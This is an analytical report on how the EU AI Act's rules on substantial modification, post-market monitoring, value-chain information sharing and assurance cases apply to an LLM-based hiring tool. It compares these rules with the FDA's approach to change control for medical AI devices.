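Monitoring often leads to changes in the system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a change is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose.

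Drift caused by the outside world doesn't meet this definition. If an employer starts to value different skills, the tool may fall below its minimum even though nobody has changed it. Article 20 then requires a correction, which may itself be a substantial modification. The supplier's update in the example does change the tool. The hiring company did not plan the update, and it pushed sensitivity below the minimum, so it appears to meet the definition even though the company had no part in it.

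*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a retailer buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and considers different changes that might follow. Schnurr wrote it for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, and the project had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

| Change | Substantial modification? |
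|---|---|
| The retailer also uses the tool for internal promotions, with new staff data and video analysis | Likely |
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Unclear, because the assessment covered entry-level jobs |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, because accuracy may shift between groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | Unclear, because the risks change although the code doesn't |
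| The vendor replaces the language model, with a significant effect on accuracy | Depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. Even changing the cut-off might count as a substantial modification. In the earlier example, lowering it from 70 to 60 took specificity below the hiring company's minimum. The company could avoid this problem by testing a range of cut-offs before release and allowing customers to choose only within that range.

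Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the initial assessment and the technical documentation. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3 excludes foreseen changes to any system. The hiring company might therefore specify in advance that it will replace the language model only if the new version reaches 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on a fixed set of CVs, and comes within five percentage points of the old version for applicants with career breaks. The faulty update would have failed the sensitivity and career-break conditions.

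A plan that allowed the company to "replace any component as needed" would make the rule meaningless. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, and asks for guidelines with examples of changes that do and don't count. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

The Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr takes as a model, allows manufacturers to reuse earlier tests in a new assessment if they cover things the modification doesn't affect. This is of limited help for AI, because a new language model can change how well the tool copes with parser errors and long CVs. The provider would therefore need evidence that the old robustness results still hold.

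The definition also applies to each system separately. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set alarm limits on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates its model under a planned change and improves accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores on a different scale from the one its provider tested, and may miss patients who are deteriorating. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification. Only Article 72's duty to analyse interaction with other AI systems directly addresses the problem, and it is not obvious which provider would have the data to do it.

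### The American approach to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews planned changes before they happen. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to do this in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. For software that marks tumours, the plan could permit retraining on images from additional scanners, as long as the new version matches the old one's sensitivity and specificity on a specified test set.

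The idea resembles the EU's exception for changes determined in advance, but an outside body sees every American plan. In the EU, a notified body would normally review the plan for an AI medical device, but the company that sells the hiring tool writes its own plan and decides whether that plan is strict enough.

A change control plan covers changes the manufacturer intends to make, but it does little about a device that stays the same while patients or scanners change. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including which metrics and data sources work, what should trigger a response, and how users affect the results. The request created no new duties. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can require further surveillance of particular devices. But a missed tumour may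 never appear in these reports if nobody connects it with the software. On paper, Article 72 goes further by requiring every provider of a high-risk system to actively collect performance data.

### What organisations do in practice

Survey evidence suggests that many deployers never check a system on their own data. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed survey responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and of those, 61% had evaluated the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. These figures are self-reported and cover evaluation in general, so the share of hospitals that keeps measuring accuracy year after year could well be lower.

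The problem may be worse in hiring. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have had an independent bias audit within the past year and to publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion over whether their tool is covered. The AI Act leaves less to the deployer's discretion, but it also relies on companies to find their own faults.

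The provider must analyse the system's performance, but the deployer usually has the outcome data needed to do so. The provider of a hiring tool knows what score the tool gave a candidate, and the employer knows how that person did in the job, but the supplier of the underlying language model knows neither. In healthcare, the University of Michigan used its own patient records to expose the weakness of the Epic sepsis model.

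Contracts only partly close this gap. The written agreement under Article 25, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers only the provider and its suppliers. No provision obliges the employer to send back outcomes, and Article 72 says only that deployers "may" provide data. The provider of a hiring system therefore has to negotiate for this data, and employers may be reluctant to hand over staff appraisals or evidence that their own selection was discriminatory.

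Data protection law limits what employers can share. The AI Act doesn't override it, so the employer needs a legal basis for passing on personal data and can't keep the data indefinitely. Logs must be kept for at least six months, but if an employer judges new staff after six months in the job, the score and CV behind the hiring decision may already be gone. A provider that intends to use these assessments should plan for a longer retention period and be ready to justify it.

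Limits on sharing sensitive data also make it harder to check for bias. The new Article 4a allows providers, and now deployers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data, so an employer that collects ethnicity data on this basis can't forward individual records to the hiring company. The employer could instead calculate sensitivity for each group and send only the totals, which the company could add up across customers. Sex and age are not in the sensitive category, so the ordinary data protection rules apply to them, and the career-break fault would be easier to investigate than one linked to ethnicity.

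### Can monitoring make up for limited testing?

There is a reasonable case for testing less before release and monitoring more afterward. Tests can't cover every employer, scanner or file format, and even a large trial tests only a version the provider may soon replace. Real use supplies the right mix of cases at little extra cost. Long delays before release also do harm if the system is better than what it would replace.

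The objection is that monitoring detects harm only after people have suffered it. The hiring tool scores 200,000 applicants a year, of whom about 20,000 are suitable. If its sensitivity falls from 88% to 76%, it wrongly rejects 2,400 more people a year, or about 46 a week. Suppose recruiters judge the suitability of 100 randomly chosen applicants a week from their CVs, including applicants the tool rejected. After eight weeks they would have seen about 80 suitable applicants, of whom the tool would have missed about 19 instead of the usual ten. That difference is enough for a fairly reliable alarm. If the company then takes two weeks to fix the fault, about 460 more suitable people than usual will have lost their chance of an interview. Some employers could still interview them, but a patient whose tumour the software missed may not get a second chance. The objection is therefore much stronger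 for diagnosis than for hiring.

A provider can't rely on monitoring alone, because Article 9 of the Act requires testing before release. A canary release can also reduce the harm done while the provider learns from real use. If the hiring company first used the updated model for only 5% of applicants, the model would score about 190 people a week, still enough to supply the 100 CVs that recruiters can label. The alarm would come just as soon, but after about 23 wrongful rejections instead of 460.

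## How can model tests, system tests and monitoring be combined into proof of conformity?

The developer of the hiring company's language model will have tested it before release, and the AI Act gives the company some rights to information about the model. Before the company plans its own tests, it needs to know how much of the developer's testing it can reuse.

### What a model's developer must share

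Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them. Punzi and colleagues point out that the required contents, listed in Annex XII, cover only high-level information about the model, its development and the origin of its data. Developers must also record their evaluation results, but in a fuller set of documents that goes only to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities. A company building on the model may therefore receive everything on the Annex XII list without seeing any test scores. Many developers publish scores anyway, but they choose which ones to release.

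The written agreement between the hiring company and its supplier could fill this gap. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the amended text, now lists AI models among the supplies that need such an agreement. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, although it is hard to see how a company that just downloads a model would negotiate an agreement. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, a law firm's copy of the recital behind the rule, also mentions suppliers of model testing and evaluation, so a laboratory that tests the model for the hiring company should also agree to share what the company needs.

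Article 25 doesn't specify what the agreement must contain, but it is more precise about cases where, for example, an employer turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking applicants and so becomes the provider. The assistant's original provider must then supply technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. The hiring company could copy that list into its own contract. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such contracts but had not yet done so, according to Punzi and colleagues.

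Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests information that suppliers might share for Article 15, including a model's average performance, how much it varies between inputs and over time, what could make it worse, and how the supplier tested the model. But the supplier only has to meet requests that are necessary for a specific legal duty, and Schnurr notes that a provider can in principle test the finished system independently. A supplier could therefore argue that its scores aren't necessary and withhold them. It would have a weaker case for withholding information the hiring company can't discover for itself, such as planned updates and known vulnerabilities, so the company should ask for that first.

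The company may also have no contract with the model's developer, because it rents the model through a cloud service. Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing chain of contracts, from developer to cloud service to hiring company. That is practical, but Article 25 says little about what the developer owes the cloud service, so the information could fail to reach the hiring company.

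The hiring company would still be responsible for the finished tool even if the developer disclosed everything, because the developer can't vouch for results that depend on the company's prompt, its cut-off or the jobs its customers advertise. The developer's tests are more useful for deciding what the hiring company should test. For example, if the developer reports that the model overlooks details in long documents, the company should add long CVs to its test set.

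### Questions without answers

Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a toolkit for recruitment systems, with 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions include what accuracy threshold the provider chose and why, which contractual safeguards keep a bought-in model accurate enough for the intended purpose, and how recruiters will learn that two candidates' scores are too close to separate. The toolkit doesn't supply the answers, and Punzi and colleagues have yet to evaluate it with users.

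They argue that closed models, which customers can use but not inspect, give providers too little evidence. This is true of evidence about a model's inner workings or training data, but less convincing for some of the evidence they list only for open models, such as regular benchmark tests and checks for declines after an update. The hiring company can run both on a closed model by sending it the same CVs again.

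In an earlier project, COMPL-AI (2024), Guldimann and colleagues tried to answer with scores. They assumed they would have access only to the model, and translated the Act's requirements for systems into tests as far as that allowed. For robustness, they changed the spelling, dialect or wording of general knowledge questions and ran several consistency checks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 and the small Mistral-7B 0.53. For the duty to declare a system's accuracy, they used public tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming.

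Some of the Act's requirements could not be translated into model tests. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that the principle of human oversight imposes no technical requirement on the model, and they found no suitable way to measure explainability. All 12 models received a perfect score for protecting personal data because the available test could not detect memorised data in any of them. A provider that used the overall average as a compliance score would be counting that test's failure as evidence of compliance.

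### Matching each check to a part of the system

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* divides the Act's demands into 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements, and links them to 66 checks. Each check is either a test, which measures behaviour, or a control, which confirms that a safeguard or procedure exists. Each targets one or more of the data, the model, the provider's processes and the final product. The table shows the seven checks listed under Article 15.

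| Check | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Stress tests with heavy loads and unusual cases | Test | Processes |
| Drift detection | Test | Data, processes |
| Fault injection | Test | Processes |
| Backup components | Control | Processes, final product |
| Adversarial testing | Test | Processes, final product |
| Handover to a person after a failure | Control | Processes, final product |
| Reliability of confidence scores | Test | Model |

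Only one of the seven targets the model. Of all 66 checks, nine include the model as a target, and only the check on confidence scores targets the model alone. These counts depend on the researchers' judgement as well as the law. The researchers describe the "model" target as including robustness and performance, so they could have assigned some adversarial tests to it.

None of the seven checks measures how often the system is right, and reliable confidence scores can't replace that measurement. If 10% of applicants are suitable and a tool gives everyone a 10% chance of being suitable, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell any two applicants apart. The framework covers accuracy under technical documentation, where it calls for evidence of performance and robustness from testing the final product. A provider that worked only through the Article 15 list would miss this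 requirement.

The framework tells a provider where to look, but not whether the results are good enough or how they fit together.

### From a list of checks to an argument

Safety engineers use an assurance case to connect the results of model tests, system tests and monitoring. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines it as a structured and auditable set of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety or security. The provider states a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each one. It also records doubts that could defeat the argument, called defeaters. The AI Act doesn't require an assurance case, but a provider could use one to organise the technical documentation it must use to demonstrate compliance.

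Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, sketch an assurance case for a system that translates code between programming languages. The main claim is that the system resists adversarial attacks. The evidence includes tests of whether a translated program still does the same thing, and scans for common security flaws. One defeater is that an attacker might change the context in a way the safeguards don't cover. The researchers argue that a language model by itself can't support a claim of robustness, because simple variations on known attacks still succeed. Their case therefore also relies on safeguards before and after the model. The sketch contains no test results, so it illustrates the method without showing that any system is robust.

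The company first has to state its claim about the hiring tool. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe without constraints from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. The Act ties performance to the intended purpose, so a constrained claim is the natural choice. The company might claim that, for nursing jobs and the file formats listed in its instructions, the tool shortlists at least 85% of suitable applicants, screens out at least 80% of unsuitable ones, and continues to do so in use.

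| Smaller claim | Evidence | Source | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognises suitable applicants from clean text | Scores for labelled CVs, with the tool's own prompt and cut-off | Model test | The people who labelled the CVs undervalued career changers |
| The whole tool recognises them from uploaded files | Results for the same CVs in their original formats | System test | One customer's job portal cuts off long CVs |
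| A technical fault doesn't cause a rejection | Results of fault injection | System test | Testers overlooked an important fault |
| Recruiters can correct the tool's mistakes | A randomised comparison of recruiters with and without the tool | Trial | Recruiters took more care than usual because they knew about the trial |
| The tool stays accurate | Regular scores for a fixed set of CVs, and labelled samples that include rejected applicants | Monitoring | The samples are too small to reveal a decline at one employer |

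The model test fully supports only the first row. Suppose the model finds 91% of suitable applicants from clean text, but the whole tool finds 88% from the original files. The company has to base its claim on the 88%. It also needs a large enough test, because the lower end of the 95% confidence interval should not fall below the 85% minimum:

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.88 × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 450

The company therefore needs about 450 suitable applicants in its test set. The 91% is still useful, because engineers can infer from the three-point gap that the parser, or another part outside the model, is causing errors.

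The trial can show whether the company has worded its claim correctly. If recruiters invite 95% of the suitable people on the shortlist, about 84% of all suitable applicants (0.88 × 0.95) are invited. The company can claim 85% for its shortlist but not for the final invitations.

Some defeaters threaten more than one row. The model test, the system test and the monitoring may all use labels from the same group of recruiters. If those recruiters undervalue career changers, all three will make the tool look better than it is, and their agreement will prove very little. The company could ask a separate group, who can't see the first labels, to assess a sample of career changers' CVs. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why a doubt matters, what assumptions lie behind it and how much it could damage the argument. According to the paper, this record is especially important when a provider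 dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can then check whether the provider was right to do so.

### Keeping the case up to date

An assurance case also helps a provider decide which tests to repeat after a change. If the supplier replaces the language model, the results in the first two rows of the table no longer describe the current tool. The recruiter trial may also be out of date, because the new model could make mistakes that are harder to spot. A test showing that the tool sends unreadable files to a recruiter before they reach the model would still be valid. The company can sort its evidence this way only if it recorded which version of each component it tested.

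*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a process that builds the argument during development. Each stage, such as preparing data or verifying the model, produces its own argument and evidence, and developers may return to an earlier stage if verification fails. Monitoring continues this process after release. If a weekly sample suggests that sensitivity has fallen below 85%, the main claim is in doubt, so the company can't simply add the result to the file. *E-LENS* (2025) also stresses that a case for a machine-learning system needs continual updates as its data and performance change.

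### When model tests can carry most of the weight

The balance of evidence is different for a system with controlled inputs and no human judgement between output and action. An infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, might use a fixed model to detect dangerous air bubbles in the tube. The pump's sensor supplies the signal, the manufacturer specifies which tubes to use, and the pump stops automatically when the model detects a bubble. Testers can inject bubbles of known size, so the labels are physical facts.

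Suppose the manufacturer records 30,000 bubbles with sensors from its production line, and the model detects all of them. By the rule of three, the model's true miss rate is probably no higher than 3/30,000, or 0.01%. A test rig could then trigger the stopping mechanism every ten seconds and complete 30,000 stops in three and a half days. If none failed, the upper limits for missed bubbles and failed stops would add up to about 0.02%. In hiring, no amount of model testing could support such a precise claim about the whole system.

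This works only if the recordings cover many pumps, tubes and fluids, because 30,000 signals from one pump would be far weaker evidence. The manufacturer also has to measure false alarms, because if the pump often stops for no reason, nurses may begin restarting it without checking, which makes human behaviour part of the problem again. Sensors also age, so some monitoring is still necessary.

Many real systems fall between the pump and the hiring tool. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* applies its framework to software that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles, developed with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. The inputs are messages between a vehicle's electronic components, which are far more uniform than CVs, but new firmware can change them. Engineers also verify detections when the model's confidence is low. The case study therefore includes drift monitoring, a simpler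 rule-based backup and human review alongside tests of the model.

### The cost for small firms

A small company could reasonably object that this is too much work. If one applicant in ten is suitable, finding 450 suitable applicants means labelling about 4,500 CVs. At five minutes each, that takes 375 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. Half an hour on each of the toolkit's 488 questions would add six weeks. There is also little ready-made help for assessing the full system, where the company needs it most. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated systems, cites a 2025 finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system.

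The company can reduce the paperwork by adapting an existing argument pattern instead of writing a new case. Most of the case will apply to every customer, so the company can write that part once and add a short section for an employer with unusual files or jobs. If the company runs the cheapest test first, it can reject an unsuitable model before paying for a trial with recruiters.

The company would still have to pay for labelling. It could save time by taking its 450 suitable applicants from people whom employers had already hired, but the test would then favour the kinds of people those employers preferred. Making a narrower claim is a better way to save money, and a company that can't afford the evidence for a broad claim has good reason not to make one. A tool sold only for nursing jobs needs far less evidence than one sold for every profession, although it will also have fewer customers.

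### Paperwork without proof

A company can also produce an impressive assurance case for a poor tool. *Defeater Cards* warns that superficial arguments often undermine the evaluation of such cases, and that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. For example, the hiring company might rate its confidence in each of its five smaller claims at 95% and report an average of 95%. If all five have to hold and the doubts about them are independent, the overall figure is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and even that depends on how sound the company's five opinions are.

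The Scania case study shows how easily a framework can be filled with intentions. Some entries describe completed work, such as tests with simulated attacks. Others describe what the team should do, such as monitor for drift or provide a detection rate, but the study reports no measured rate. That is acceptable in an illustration of work in progress, but it would not demonstrate conformity.

Language models could make reviews cheaper. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) instructs a model to check whether the arguments in an assurance case cover its conclusion, and to list problems and possible defeaters. Such a review might reveal that the hiring company has no evidence about scanned CVs. But the document alone can't establish whether the company really tested 450 suitable applicants or quietly removed the difficult ones.

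Someone outside the company has to check the evidence itself, but the law usually doesn't require this for a hiring tool before release. A large customer or a national authority could do it by uploading its own labelled CVs. Out of 100 suitable applicants, the tool would miss about 12 if its sensitivity were 88%, as claimed, but about 24 if it were actually 76%.
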